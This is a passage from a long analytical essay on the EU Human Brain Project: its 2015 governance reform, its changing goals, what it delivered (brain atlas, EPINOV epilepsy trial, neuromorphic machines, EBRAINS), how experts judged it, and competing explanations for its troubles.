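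The HBP's communication also improved more slowly than the assessment implies. In September 2015, six months after the mediators called whole-brain simulation premature, the HBP's slides for national funders still included a "working simulation of the brain" in the list of what it would develop, along with new treatments for mental illness. The HBP needed these funders' money most, so it was still tempted to promise a lot.

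### New people and new boards

The leadership changed fastest. The executive committee was gone before either report came out, and a 22-member board took over. Markram's influence fell quickly. By that autumn, according to Ebell, he was sending a representative to internal meetings instead of attending them himself. Scientific American also reported that his own management had ordered him not to speak to the press.

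The board asked a working group to design a permanent structure. Its members included directors of CERN, the European Space Agency and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, all of which have long experience of running science that several countries pay for. As Amunts, Ebell and colleagues (2016) explained in *The Human Brain Project*, an article in the journal *Neuron*, the new structure had three main parts:

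- **The Stakeholder Board** had one representative from each member country and made the final decisions.
- **The Science and Infrastructure Board** led the research and proposed the plan for each new grant.
- **The Directorate** managed the core project.

The Science and Infrastructure Board elected Amunts as its chair in June 2016. She had previously co-directed the subproject on human brain data.

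This was a real improvement. Scientists still proposed plans that would pay for their own laboratories, but representatives of the countries now had to approve the plans. Ebell also said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for its funding every two years. The signatories of the open letter had asked for independent scientists to join a steering committee, but the new structure gave outside scientists mainly an advisory role.

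Changing the coordinator took much longer. The agreement that the Commission signed in October 2015 started a process to spread legal responsibility across several institutions, but the HBP had not settled details such as the location of the new headquarters. A year later, Amunts and colleagues expected the new legal entity to be set up "soon". EPFL, Markram's university, was still the coordinator in June 2020, so it answered to the Commission for the project's grants for about five years after the board removed him from the project's leadership.

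The reforms also did not change the Commission's own procedures. Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist in Munich who served on the mediation committee, told Scientific American that the problem was less the HBP than how the EU makes decisions.

### The return of cognitive neuroscience

The HBP published its call for projects in systems and cognitive neuroscience on 15 May 2015, closed it on 3 July and chose four projects in September. The Commission put the funding at €8.9 million over two years, exactly a tenth of the first core grant, although the HBP's slides give €8 million. Previously, only existing partners could have received this money. The HBP had left the content of the subproject open until the call closed, so outside applicants could shape it.

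Amunts told *Nature* in November that the project had followed the committee's advice to start with a few brain functions, and had picked memory, the sleep–wake cycle, visual processing and consciousness. Amunts and colleagues later gave more detail. Researchers would study how people recognise an object in different settings by combining several senses. They would also study memory for events and how it fails in old age and dementia, using computer models and robots to check the experiments. Other work would examine how the same brain tissue produces both sleep and waking, and look for the mechanisms of consciousness in mice and humans.

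Some of these choices were easier to test than others. Psychologists have good ways of measuring memory and object recognition, and researchers can easily record the change from sleep to waking. Consciousness is much harder to measure, since scientists do not agree on what a theory of it has to explain. The committee's own examples, navigation and goal-directed decisions, would have been easier to score.

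The HBP also created six "co-design projects", in which neuroscientists and engineers worked together on particular parts of the infrastructure. The scientists would explain what they needed in enough detail for the engineers to build it. This directly addressed the earlier mistake of excluding likely users from the design of tools meant for them. Pipa and colleagues credit the co-design projects with many influential publications from 2018 onwards.

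The committee's advice on primates had less effect at first. The programme that Amunts and colleagues described in 2016 included experiments on mice and humans but none on monkeys. However, one of the project's final demonstrations compared brain activity in mice, monkeys and humans.

### Doubts in 2015

The critics approved of the mediation but waited to see what would come of it. In September 2015 Mainen told Science|Business that it was still unclear what the new governance would change in practice, or whether the HBP would follow the scientific recommendations. He thought the changes were "in the right direction" but might prove too small. Dayan wanted to see the new funding agreement before judging. One critical issue for him was how the HBP could become a "service" useful to neuroscientists.

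The Commission and the HBP signed the agreement on 30 October. It set out the project's governance and the partners' scientific roles for the next seven and a half years, as Swissinfo reported in *New deal confirms Human Brain Project funding*. The Commission said the agreement took "full account" of the mediators and its own experts, and was confident that the agreement dealt with the neuroscientists' concerns.

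Some key neuroscientists from the ramp-up phase had decided to sit out the next phase and see how it went, according to Scientific American's reprint of the *Nature* report on the signing. Frégnac called the mediation report "a very important step" but thought it was much too early to judge its effects. "We are still sceptical," he said. Marquardt himself said the HBP still had to regain the confidence of scientists and the public.

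The neuroscientists had good reason to wait. By the end of 2015 the HBP had removed the people they blamed and funded some of the research they wanted, but it had not yet explained what all its work was supposed to achieve.

### The mission in 2016

In the fullest answer, a *Neuron* article of November 2016, Amunts and colleagues wrote that the HBP's main objective was to build a lasting European research infrastructure for brain science. They wrote that the project had "confirmed" this goal after its first outside review, with more explicit emphasis on infrastructure. The 2012 proposal had also put an infrastructure first, which supports their account, but the change of emphasis was large. Simulation was now one method among several, alongside experiments, data analysis and theory.

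They also kept a scientific ambition, to "decode" the human brain. They explained this by describing how the HBP would work. Its researchers would study the brain at every level from molecules to large networks, build models from the results, and test the models' predictions in new experiments. This is a sensible way to do neuroscience, but it leaves unclear what a decoded brain would be. In this respect the new goal was even vaguer than the old one, because people can at least argue about whether a simulation of the brain exists.

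Some of the smaller goals were much clearer. The theorists planned to model the whole mouse brain with population models. This was a definite product, although Amunts and colleagues did not say how accurate the model had to be. Other teams were to produce the most complete map of any vertebrate brain, covering every level from genes to behaviour.

The best test appears in the HBP's 2015 slides, where the project set itself the goal of being on the ESFRI roadmap by 2018. ESFRI, the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures, is a body of national representatives that selects facilities important to all of Europe. The goal had a definite result and a date, and people outside the project would judge whether it was met. EBRAINS joined the roadmap in 2021, three years late. A place on the roadmap shows that governments think an infrastructure is well planned and worth having, but it is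 much weaker evidence of whether the infrastructure has helped anyone to understand the brain.

Amunts and colleagues also reported that the platforms had attracted over 700 outside users since opening in March 2016. They did not compare this with a target or describe what the users had achieved, so it is hard to tell whether 700 was a good result.

The new objective was also not fully funded. Amunts and colleagues acknowledged that the core project was "not conceived or funded to deliver a large-scale operational-grade research facility". Member countries would have to supply some of the parts and help join them together. The mediators had asked for objectives that the HBP could afford, but a year and a half later its main objective still depended on contributions it had not secured.

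On the whole, the reform replaced a hard goal with an easier one. The mediators had recommended this in part, and they were right to. Nobody knew how to simulate a human brain in ten years, whereas databases, atlases and computing services were feasible and likely to be useful. The new goal was also easier to check, because outsiders could try the platforms, count the users and see whether governments were willing to support them.

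But these all tested the infrastructure. The HBP still had no agreed test for its neuroscience, although it now had most of what it needed to create one. It could have chosen one of its four brain functions, published a list of experimental results that its models had to predict, and asked scientists outside the project to judge the outcome before the next two-year grant. Amunts and colleagues did not propose such a test.

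## What the project delivered and how it was judged

By the time it closed in September 2023, the HBP had helped produce a detailed atlas of the human brain, software for planning epilepsy surgery, two brain-inspired computers, a test for consciousness and EBRAINS. Even Frégnac, one of its most persistent critics, called the atlases state of the art. But he found the results disappointing for the money, while the Commission's experts judged the project a success. They disagreed largely because they measured the project against different goals.

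### The brain atlas

The Multilevel Human Brain Atlas is a three-dimensional map that anyone can explore online. Amunts, whose group at Jülich led the work, described it as "a little bit like Google Maps, but for the brain". To make it, researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and scanned the slices. They marked the borders between brain areas based on how the cells were packed and layered, then rebuilt each brain on a computer.

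These borders vary from person to person, so the atlas combines data from several brains into more than 200 maps that give the probability that a point belongs to a particular area. According to Pipa and colleagues, the atlas also links the maps to data on nerve fibres, chemical receptors and brain function. The HBP made similar atlases of rat and monkey brains.

The maps let researchers ask more precise questions. In one study, they compared brain scans of 73 people with depression and 73 healthy people. The frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, looks like a single area on an ordinary scan, but the atlas divides it into two. Using this division, the researchers found the most informative differences in the inner part of the left frontal pole. *Nature* reported in August 2023 that HBP scientists had also found six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex.

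The atlas is probably the HBP's clearest scientific success, because researchers can use it whatever they think of brain simulation. About 1,500 people a month used it in 2024. However, Amunts and her collaborators published BigBrain, the atlas's most detailed model of a single brain, in June 2013, four months before the HBP began.

### The epilepsy model and its trial

Surgeons can sometimes cure epilepsy by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but that tissue is hard to find. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, about 40% of patients with drug-resistant epilepsy still have seizures after surgery, a rate that has barely improved in 50 years.

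The Virtual Epileptic Patient is software meant to help. It uses the population models of The Virtual Brain, and a review, *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, sets out the steps:

1. Researchers use an MRI scan to divide the patient's brain into regions, and a second kind of scan to estimate how strongly the regions are connected.
2. They give each region a set of equations that can switch between normal activity and a seizure.
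3. They adjust how easily each region starts a seizure until the model reproduces recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain.
4. The regions that start seizures most easily in the fitted model are the likely source, and surgeons can simulate removing them.

The researchers first tested the software on the records of 53 patients. It had a precision of 0.6, meaning the doctors had also picked about 60% of the regions it picked. This is hard to interpret because surgery based on the doctors' judgement often fails, so either the software or the doctors could have been wrong when they disagreed.

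A clinical trial can settle this by measuring what happens to patients. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University and his colleagues launched one, EPINOV, in June 2019. It recruited 356 people in France, at either 11 hospitals (*Nature*) or 13 (Pipa and colleagues). According to Veeva, which republishes entries from the US trial registry, the researchers randomly assigned patients to two groups. Surgeons see the model's results for one group and plan as usual for the other. Everyone knows which group a patient is in. This is hard to avoid when surgeons have to use the model, but it could affect how patients and doctors report seizures.

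The trial has not yet shown whether the model helps. In July 2024, Pipa and colleagues expected results within months. But at an EBRAINS meeting in December 2025, Jirsa presented only "first insights", and a colleague described two patients. For one of them, the model predicted that surgeons could have stopped the seizures by removing less tissue, but nobody had performed that operation. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026, with the analysis to follow, so the main results will probably not appear before 2027.

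Pipa and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe the model's benefits for surgery as "validated through the EPINOV trial", especially as they noted in the next sentence that the results were still to come. Even if the results were good, the software would not reach hospitals straight away. Jean-Marc Ferrier, who runs VB-Tech, the company developing it, said the commercial version would need further clinical studies.

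Still, EPINOV is the best-tested part of the HBP's medical work, because it compares patients treated with and without the model. The Virtual Brain began before the HBP, but the project can claim some of the credit for the trial, which Jirsa told *Nature* was "something I would not have been able to do outside of EBRAINS". Nobody planned this work in 2013, and Pipa and colleagues call modelling individual patients an "unforeseen" advance.

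### Brain-inspired computers

A supercomputer typically needs several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed brain network. This makes it impractical to study learning, which can take hours or days. The HBP supported two machines that tackle the problem in different ways.

SpiNNaker, built in Manchester, links a very large number of ARM processors, the type found in mobile phones. It simulates neurons in real time, in steps of a thousandth of a second, which makes it suitable for controlling robots. BrainScaleS, built in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits that behave electrically like neurons. It runs about 10,000 times faster than a real brain, so it could simulate a day of brain activity in about nine seconds.

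Both machines existed before the HBP. The project mainly contributed the software that turned them into services other researchers could use, and it helped develop a second generation of each. Pipa and colleagues say the machines are still the only large ones of their kind open to the public.

Several HBP groups tried to run the same model of a small cortical circuit in real time. SpiNNaker succeeded first, in 2020, with fairly old technology. Groups using supercomputers and graphics chips later matched it with much newer hardware. Speed alone is therefore no longer a good reason to build specialized machines for a circuit of this size, though they may still use less power.

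In its proposal, the HBP hoped this work would produce efficient machines that would learn and develop like a brain, but most of the decade's progress in AI came from conventional neural networks running on graphics chips. The brain-inspired computers may still find a market. SpiNNcloud Systems, a spin-off from the Technical University of Dresden, is selling the second-generation SpiNNaker and has pilot projects with BMW and the chipmaker Infineon.

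### Medical devices

Some patients with severe brain injuries are conscious but cannot move or speak, so doctors may think they are unconscious. The perturbational complexity index is a way to check for consciousness without asking the patient to do anything. A doctor sends a magnetic pulse through the skull and records the brain's electrical response. In a conscious person, the response spreads between regions and keeps changing, while in deep sleep or under many anaesthetics it is much simpler. A computer measures the complexity by how far it can compress the recording.

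Researchers in Milan and Wisconsin developed the index and founded a company, Intrinsic Powers, to turn it into a clinical device. Pipa and colleagues count this among the innovations that came from the HBP, but the US patent they list has a number from mid-2013, before the project started. The HBP supported later work on the method but cannot have been its origin.

Two other companies work on implants. Phosphoenix, which grew out of research at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, is developing one for blind people. A camera in a pair of glasses films the scene, a pocket computer simplifies the image, and the implant stimulates the visual part of the brain so that the user sees a pattern of dots. Onward Medical, an EPFL spin-off, works on implants that stimulate the spinal cord to help paralysed people move. Pipa and colleagues are more cautious about Onward, crediting it only "in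 part" to research the HBP supported.

### EBRAINS and its users

EBRAINS brings most of these products together. In 2024 it offered more than 1,000 datasets, 250 models and about 160 tools, searchable through a system called the Knowledge Graph. A researcher can look up a brain area in the atlas, find data on it, build a model and run it on one of the partner supercomputers. Some of the best-known tools, including the simulation programs NEST and NEURON, came from outside the HBP, while the project developed a newer simulator called Arbor.

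John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, the main American brain research programme, told *Nature* that the shift to EBRAINS had produced a valuable tool. Similar platforms exist, but according to the article none offers the same scale and services.

Some of the original six platforms did less well. Pipa and colleagues found that use of the medical informatics platform, which analyses patient records without moving them out of hospitals, "has remained limited". Smaller systems for particular kinds of data seemed to them to work better. They also found it unclear how the robotics work related to EBRAINS.

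In September 2023 EBRAINS had 8,475 users from 1,491 institutions, and it later passed 10,000 users. Pipa and colleagues call the 8,475 "returning users" in their summary, but in a later chapter they warn that the figures may be biased because people who logged in only once are not counted separately. They also did not know how many users came from outside the HBP.

The number of institutions is a little more informative. Most of the 1,491 must have been outside the HBP, which had 155, but a single login may have been enough to add an institution to the list. Nobody has published how many outside researchers have used EBRAINS to get a result they could not have got otherwise, which is the figure that would matter most.

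### Papers, patents and companies

Pipa and colleagues credit the HBP with more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 start-ups.

The publications include 2,250 journal articles and 124 theses. Markram had estimated in 2014 that another €50 million for neuroscience would add 200 to 500 papers. At that rate, the €607 million the HBP eventually received would have produced between about 2,400 and 6,100 papers through ordinary grants. By its founder's estimate, then, the project published an unremarkable number of papers. However, the estimate was rough, and the HBP also spent money on software and databases, which are mostly not reflected in a count of papers.

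Of the 92 patent filings, 12 had led to patents and about 35 were awaiting a decision. Pipa and colleagues do not explain what happened to the remaining 45 or so. Their list of 12 covers only nine inventions, because one epilepsy method appears three times and a database index twice. One of the 12 has a number ending in A1, the European code for a published application rather than a granted patent.

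The list of start-ups is similarly broad. It includes VB-Tech, SpiNNcloud and the three device companies, but also two firms marked as "key user only" of a piece of software. Researchers often count anything connected to a grant, so the totals may include things that would exist without the HBP.

### The ten-year assessment

The Commission published the assessment by Pipa and colleagues on 19 September 2024. *Independent expert report*, by the EBRAINS press office, described the assessment's conclusion as "strongly positive". The assessment is the most complete public account of what the HBP achieved, but it has several weaknesses as a measurement.

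The Commission appointed five outside experts to judge the HBP, four of them university professors and one from a neurotechnology company. All five had already taken part in some or all of the Commission's periodic reviews of the project. This helped because they knew a very complicated project well, and Frégnac himself wanted the same experts to follow a flagship from start to finish. But they were also partly judging the results of their own advice, and it would have been awkward for them to conclude that the project had gone badly wrong. Adding a few experts who had never reviewed the HBP would have reduced this problem without losing the others' knowledge.

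Most of the experts' evidence also came from the project or the Commission. They used the HBP's final report, activity reports and brochures, and the Commission's earlier reviews. They interviewed members of the HBP consortium and named three of them: Amunts, who led its science; Jan Bjaalie, who worked on its data services; and Steve Furber, who designed SpiNNaker. These three knew more than almost anyone about what the project had done. But the experts mention no interviews with people who had left the project, or with outsiders who had tried EBRAINS and given up.

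They report that the HBP exceeded nine of its 15 KPIs, particularly those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed data and models to it. They do not list the 15 indicators or their targets, or explain how the HBP did on the other six. Without the targets, readers cannot tell whether nine out of 15 is a good score. Frégnac thought that KPIs suited industrial projects better than basic brain research, where much of the work is exploratory and results can take years to publish. This is a fair objection to using KPIs to judge the science, but they are a reasonable way to judge infrastructure as long as the targets are public.

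The choice of goal probably affected the verdict most. In their summary, Pipa and colleagues say the HBP's specific objective was to develop an infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, share and model data about the brain. They later quote the original proposal's aim "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" and mention that the simulation platform was supposed to work up from the mouse brain to the human one, but they never judge the project against either goal. They call simulation "probably one of the most successful" parts of the HBP because of other work, mainly The Virtual Brain.

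Their detailed chapters are considerably more critical than the summary:

- **Cognition.** In the early years, the research rarely went beyond the state of the art and produced "no major breakthroughs", mainly because it made little use of the project's other resources. Even near the end, some studies seemed to have little to do with the HBP's goals, such as one on mental decline in people with kidney disease.
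- **Brain-inspired AI.** The work was "quite fragmented", and few of its products had reached EBRAINS.
- **Robotics.** The HBP never worked out a strategy covering its many possible applications.
- **Whole-brain models.** They could not yet represent meaningful processes such as thinking.

These findings make the assessment more believable, since experts who only wanted to praise the HBP would have left them out. They also largely match the critics' complaints. The main difference is that Pipa and colleagues treated the fragmentation as a weakness in a successful project, while the critics thought it showed that the project had failed.

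### What journalists and scientists concluded

Ed Yong applied the strictest measure in a 2019 article for *The Atlantic*, comparing Markram's promise of a simulated human brain within ten years with what existed ten years later. The promise had clearly not been met, although Markram had made it about the Blue Brain Project rather than the Human Brain Project.

*Nature*'s feature was more balanced, partly because it included two versions of the goal. It opened with the "audacious goal" of understanding the human brain by modelling it in a computer, and later said that a key aim at the launch was to develop tools and infrastructure. It reported that the HBP had failed to simulate the whole brain but had produced "some important and useful science".

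The scientists it quoted were divided. Fred Wolf, a theorist at Göttingen who left the HBP after signing the open letter, expected a ten-year project to produce a conceptual breakthrough and did not think the HBP had. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, complained that the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer: "Basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain." Frégnac said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

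Ngai defended the emphasis on collecting data and argued that big science need not always aim for a moonshot when the steps towards the main goal are uncertain. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was also outside the HBP, thought its lasting achievement was to bring scientists together around common goals. He doubted that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious" aim, but he did not want "another HBP as it was in the beginning".

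The complaint about fragmentation is hard to dismiss because some of the project's own leaders shared it. A month before the project ended, Jirsa, who sat on the HBP's board, said the robotics work had "zero link" to the more clinical research.

Frégnac's 2023 assessment also has limits. He wrote that he had not used the HBP's platforms and did not mean to evaluate what individual scientists had delivered. His main criticism was that neuroscientists' central concepts had hardly changed, although the technology had progressed remarkably. He also asked what fraction of Europe's brain data had reached the new databases, and whether the project had created a new community of researchers or mostly funded existing groups. He knew of no independent study that could answer the second question.

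Frégnac blamed the changing objectives and reviewers for the lack of a "common evaluation grid", a single scale for comparing the project in 2023 with the project in 2013. The later assessment could describe ten years of results, but it still had no fixed goals to compare them with.

### New versions of the goal

In 2023 and 2024 the HBP's leaders described its purpose in several new ways. Jirsa told *Nature* that researchers now had everything they needed to build "a real digital brain twin". He uses "digital twin" to mean a model that combines general equations with one person's scans, like the one in EPINOV, though to many readers his statement must have sounded like the original promise.

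In a 2023 paper that eventually had more than 100 authors, the HBP's scientists and their collaborators rejected a full replica of the brain, meant to represent every aspect of it at every level, as neither achievable nor clearly useful. They distinguished such a replica from "purpose-driven digital twins".

This is the closest the HBP's community came to a formal verdict on the idea that had made the project famous. The position is sensible because a model built for one purpose can leave out whatever that purpose does not need. It also makes success easier to define, since a model for epilepsy surgery can be judged by whether it helps surgeons. But if a full replica has no clear use, the critics were right to question the goal as well as the deadline. Frégnac welcomed the clarification but thought the word "twin" would keep misleading the public.

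When the assessment came out in 2024, Amunts described a broader goal, saying the HBP's vision had been to change how neuroscientists work "in the age of digital tools and computing". Neuroscience did change in this direction between 2013 and 2023, but the United States and Japan ran large brain projects over the same years, and computers improved everywhere. To judge whether the HBP achieved this goal, someone would have to separate its influence from these other factors, and nobody has tried.

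### The score against each goal

The table compares the results with the HBP's four original goals and with the objective in the 2024 assessment.

| Goal | Test | Evidence by 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate the human brain | A model that behaves like a real brain down to its cells | Whole-brain models of average activity, and cellular models of small parts | Not met |
| Understand the brain | New explanations that predict the results of experiments | Better maps and many separate findings, but no general theory | Met in small parts |
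| Treat brain diseases | Better results for patients in clinical trials | EPINOV, still without published results | Not yet known |
| Build a data and computing platform | Outsiders get results they could not have got otherwise | A working platform and some good examples, but no count of such results | Partly met |
| Develop a research infrastructure (the 2024 version) | The infrastructure exists and researchers use it | EBRAINS, with more than 10,000 users | Met |

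The same HBP results look like a clear failure by the standard in the first row and a clear success by the standard in the last. The last two rows describe the same product, but the 2024 standard is easier to meet because it does not require EBRAINS to have affected anyone's research.

The fourth row is probably the fairest to use, because the HBP's funding proposal already gave priority to the platforms. But the Commission also advertised a brain model by 2023, and the public can reasonably hold the project to that.

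The third row could still change if EPINOV shows that more patients become free of seizures when surgeons use the model. The HBP would then have contributed to an improvement in treatment, which would be valuable but far short of the promise to tackle hundreds of brain disorders.

### EBRAINS in 2026

EBRAINS narrowly survived the end of the HBP. In March 2023 the Commission turned down its application for €38 million. After talks with the HBP, the Commission reopened the call in June and eventually awarded the money. According to EBRAINS, the grant runs from January 2024 to the end of 2026 and involves 59 institutions in 16 countries. It averages almost €13 million a year, less than a third of what the EU paid the HBP each year in its last phase.

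The EBRAINS team has to apply again to replace this grant. In CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research*, a 2026 call for proposals, the Commission asks applicants to run EBRAINS, improve its services and attract a wide range of users, including companies.

For now, EBRAINS depends on EU projects like these and on fees from its national members, according to CORDIS. It had 11 national nodes when the current grant began, each run by institutions in one country. The plan is to turn EBRAINS into a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for digital services that several countries run together. The countries would make binding commitments, and EBRAINS would be in full operation from 2029 to 2036. These commitments would address a weakness the HBP had from the start, when half of its budget depended on national money that nobody had promised.

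EBRAINS has also joined the European Partnership for Brain Health, a ten-year programme that began in January 2026 with a planned budget of about €500 million. It is only an associate partner and says its role is to contribute expertise in digital infrastructure. EBRAINS has asked researchers to suggest priorities for its own plan for 2026 to 2036, though the chosen ideas will receive no direct funding. It intends to review the plan after three years and update it every five years after that.

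Pipa and colleagues advised EBRAINS to focus on making its tools easier to use and able to serve more people. They also expected it to rely more on private investment, which would mean persuading companies that EBRAINS was worth paying for. It was still free to use in late 2025. The project preparing its new legal form also has to define indicators of how efficiently EBRAINS works.

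## Which explanations of the trouble hold up

Neuroscientists revolted against the HBP in 2014, nobody simulated a human brain, and when the project ended people still disagreed about whether it had succeeded. Critics and officials have offered five main explanations for this trouble: the goals were unclear, the central goal was impossible, too few people held the power, the funder rewarded big promises, and a heavy administration wasted the ten years. None accounts for all of it, but several can be true at once because they explain different events.

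Frégnac published the most detailed diagnosis in November 2023, six weeks after the HBP closed. As a former participant and a public critic, he knew the project well but was not neutral. He also wrote mainly about failures, because he thought scientists learn more from them than from successes.

### Unclear goals

The HBP's history fits the explanation that unclear goals caused the trouble. Scientists joined with different ideas of what the project was for, and nobody could settle at the end whether it had worked. Cognitive neuroscientists joined to help understand the brain, but the project's leaders then dropped them, calling it a computing project. Each side could find support in the HBP's own documents. Ten years later, Frégnac and the Commission's experts looked at much the same results and reached opposite verdicts.

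The HBP's own members noticed the shifting aims. Stahl and Bitsch took part in the project's work on ethics and described it in *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* (2023). They acknowledged that the "internal interpretation and external perception" of the HBP had changed over time. They thought the 2015 reforms had made its direction very clear. That is fair, but the change also made it harder to judge the project in 2023 by what it had promised in 2013.

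Unclear goals explain the timing less well. The goals were as vague in 2010 as in 2014, and many neuroscientists still signed up. The vagueness probably helped hold them together, since a theorist, a chip designer and a brain surgeon could all see their own work in the plan. That unity lasted until the leaders had to decide what to fund in the main phase. Unclear goals made some dispute likely at that point, but they do not explain why it became a public revolt.

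They also do not explain why the HBP didn't produce a computer model of the human brain by 2023, which was one of the easiest of its scientific promises to understand.

### A goal out of reach

One explanation is that the project's real goal was to simulate the human brain, which nobody could have done in ten years. If so, we would expect experts to have doubted the goal in advance, and a better-run project with the same aim to have failed too.

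Many experts did doubt it. Eilon Vaadia, who directed a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told Scientific American in 2015, "None of us believe that what he's promised can be done." That year, Haueis and Slaby described a consensus among neuroscientists that most of the data needed to constrain such a model did not exist.

The Blue Brain Project is close to an example of a better-run HBP. It had Markram's goal, a single leader, its own Swiss funding and no revolt. It also began with rodents, whose brains are far smaller than ours. When it closed in 2024, after 19 years, it had still not simulated a whole mouse brain. This is good evidence that the HBP would not have simulated a human brain even with perfect management.

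But an impossible goal does not explain the revolt. Markram announced the simulation in 2009, and neuroscientists did not organise against it until five years later, in a letter that was mostly about the HBP's narrowness and management. Nor does an impossible goal explain the final disagreement, because if everyone had accepted the simulation as the goal, they would have agreed in 2023 that the project had failed.

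But an impossible goal may have made the other goals vaguer. A team that doubts it can deliver a simulation has a good reason to talk about infrastructure, and the HBP already did so in its 2012 proposal.

### Too much power in a few hands

Concentrated power fits the timing best. If it caused the trouble, the trouble should have followed a decision that a few people forced on many others, and eased once those few lost control. The three leaders removed cognitive neuroscience in the spring of 2014, the open letter followed in July, and there was no second revolt after the board dissolved the executive committee.

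Research funders also blamed the way the Flagships were run. In *On FET Flagships* (2016), Science Europe, an association of national research organisations, listed three weaknesses of the scheme, starting with the lack of "efficient, transparent and flexible" governance. The others were complicated administration and too little national money. Science Europe's members had an interest in this diagnosis because they wanted more say in choosing and running Flagships, but the mediators had reached a similar conclusion about the HBP.

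Conflicts of interest may have done the HBP more harm than the concentration of power itself, since one person can have a lot of influence without causing a revolt. Frégnac thinks the HBP should have learned from Germany's Bernstein network, which had withdrawn from the project. The German research ministry spent over €200 million on the network, and Frégnac gives much of the credit to one persistent ministry official, Christiane Buchholz. She had no laboratory competing for the money, whereas Markram and other HBP board members voted on funding for their own projects.

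Sharing power did not fix the science either, as the Commission's experts still found much of the later work fragmented. Frégnac has the impression that the groups with constant funding were closely tied to whichever institution led the project, first EPFL and then Jülich, while others came and went. He acknowledges that nobody has done the study of the HBP's networks that could confirm this. If he is right, the reforms replaced one set of central groups with another.

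### A funder that rewarded big promises

Christoph Ebell, who became the HBP's executive director after the revolt, told Scientific American how the promises grew. Someone in a meeting would ask for more exciting wording, and then "you start promising more, and everyone starts repeating it, even the scientists". He said this feedback loop was very effective with so much money at stake. The HBP's sweeping entry for the Commission's contest supports his account, even though it suited him to blame the contest and the people who ran the project before him.

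The worry is much older than the HBP. In 1961 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, warned that big science was bringing "a journalistic flavor" into research. He feared that scientists would come to value the spectacular over the perceptive.

However, the contest did not create Markram's ambition, since he gave his TED talk in July 2009, a year before it opened. The Commission made the mistake of choosing his promise and then advertising it.

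Other funders reward big promises too. Thomas Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Scientific American that members of Congress "always want to know what the new idea is". The Graphene Flagship, which won the same European contest, had similar problems with expectations. Its director, Jari Kinaret, had to calm impatient observers, according to The Next Web (2022), which noted that inventions typically take five to seven decades to win a significant share of a market. In June 2015, the project's participants told members of the European Parliament that they needed at least ten more years to deliver commercial applications (Research Professional News, *Graphene Flagship defends slow progress*, 2015).

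Graphene got some bad press for overpromising, but its scientists did not threaten a boycott. So while the funder's incentives help to explain the HBP's ambitious goal and the widespread disappointment, they explain the revolt less well.

### Administration and short contracts

Frégnac argues that the HBP wasted much of the advantage of having ten years. It filled its 52 administrative posts before it had settled its science, although its partner institutions already had administrators. Those institutions also took overheads out of their research money, so administration cost more than the official 7–8% of the budget, but Frégnac could not find a reliable total. He adds that EBRAINS later asked the EU for several dozen more administrative posts and did not get them.

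Administration was due to get as much money as theoretical neuroscience, perhaps because the theory budget was too small. Administration's official share of the budget is not especially high for a project with over 100 partners. In 2021 the Graphene Flagship was spending about 10% of its remaining money on administrative services, although these included product testing and work on technical standards. Carrozza and colleagues noted that management took a smaller share of the budget in the Flagships than in smaller programmes, but cautioned that this share might not be a satisfactory measure of efficiency.

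Frégnac's point about hiring is more convincing. A ten-year project should be able to offer long contracts, but some of the HBP's partners limited postdoctoral researchers to two years. French universities and the national research centre CNRS did this because a law could have required them to give permanent jobs to people who stayed longer. According to Frégnac, HBP contracts were on average shorter than those in ordinary research grants. Brain research often takes several years to publish, so people left before finishing their work and their teams lowered their ambitions. He suggests that employers in different countries could have taken turns hiring the same person.

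Reporting also became more demanding. Frégnac writes that the mediation reduced trust between the Commission and national administrations, and that the project then monitored the output of each postdoctoral researcher, engineer and even animal-care technician more closely. Frégnac doubted that key performance indicators suited basic research, whereas Carrozza and colleagues found the existing ones too conventional and wanted better ones, with a common system for comparing Flagships.

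Administration and short contracts probably made the HBP less productive, but it is hard to see them as the main cause of its trouble. They would be expected to produce slow, disconnected research, which fits the experts' complaints about fragmentation. But short contracts cannot have caused a revolt nine months after the project began, and the closer monitoring came after the revolt. The evidence on hiring is also thin, since Frégnac gives no figures for the average contract and his examples are French. Graphene received the same two-year grants from the Commission, and its French partners presumably worked under the same employment law.

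### Frégnac's alternative

Frégnac would have organised the project around a few "hard problems" instead of a simulation of the whole brain. Neuroscientists would have to agree that each problem mattered and show that it needed several disciplines to work together. He proposes 10 to 20 teams, each with 5 to 20 laboratories chosen for a particular combination of skills. That gives 50 to 400 laboratories, so the project could have been about as big as the HBP.

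He would also have set up an "integrator", a group of theorists and interdisciplinary laboratories working full-time to combine the teams' results, and required it to produce a theory that made testable predictions. The teams would have agreed on data standards before they started, and theorists would have helped design the experiments that supplied data for their models. Frégnac complains that the HBP spent little on making older databases compatible. Its models therefore had to combine measurements from different laboratories, made under very different conditions.

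Much of this is sensible. A team working on one problem can more easily tell whether it is making progress, and the HBP moved in this direction by choosing four brain functions in 2015. The integrator would also have been responsible for the connections between projects, which the HBP neglected for years.

But the plan's overall goal is still unclear. Frégnac says it should be a unified theory of the brain that links structure and function at every scale, without saying how anyone would recognise such a theory. The project could therefore end in the same argument about whether it had succeeded. The integrator's predictions would help only if the project decided in advance which ones mattered and who would test them.

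Frégnac's proposals for management also conflict with each other. He wants ten years of guaranteed funding, so that researchers can plan ahead and offer longer jobs. But the HBP reformed itself in 2015 partly because it still needed the Commission to sign the agreement for its later grants. If the money had been guaranteed for ten years, Markram's committee would have been much harder to remove. Frégnac would guard against this with a board of scientific directors who had no conflicts of interest. Most scientists with the right expertise, however, have laboratories that could use the money, so outsiders would probably still need the power to stop payments.

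### Comparable projects

Comparing the HBP with four similar projects can help test the five explanations. The comparisons are imperfect because no project differs from the HBP in only one respect.

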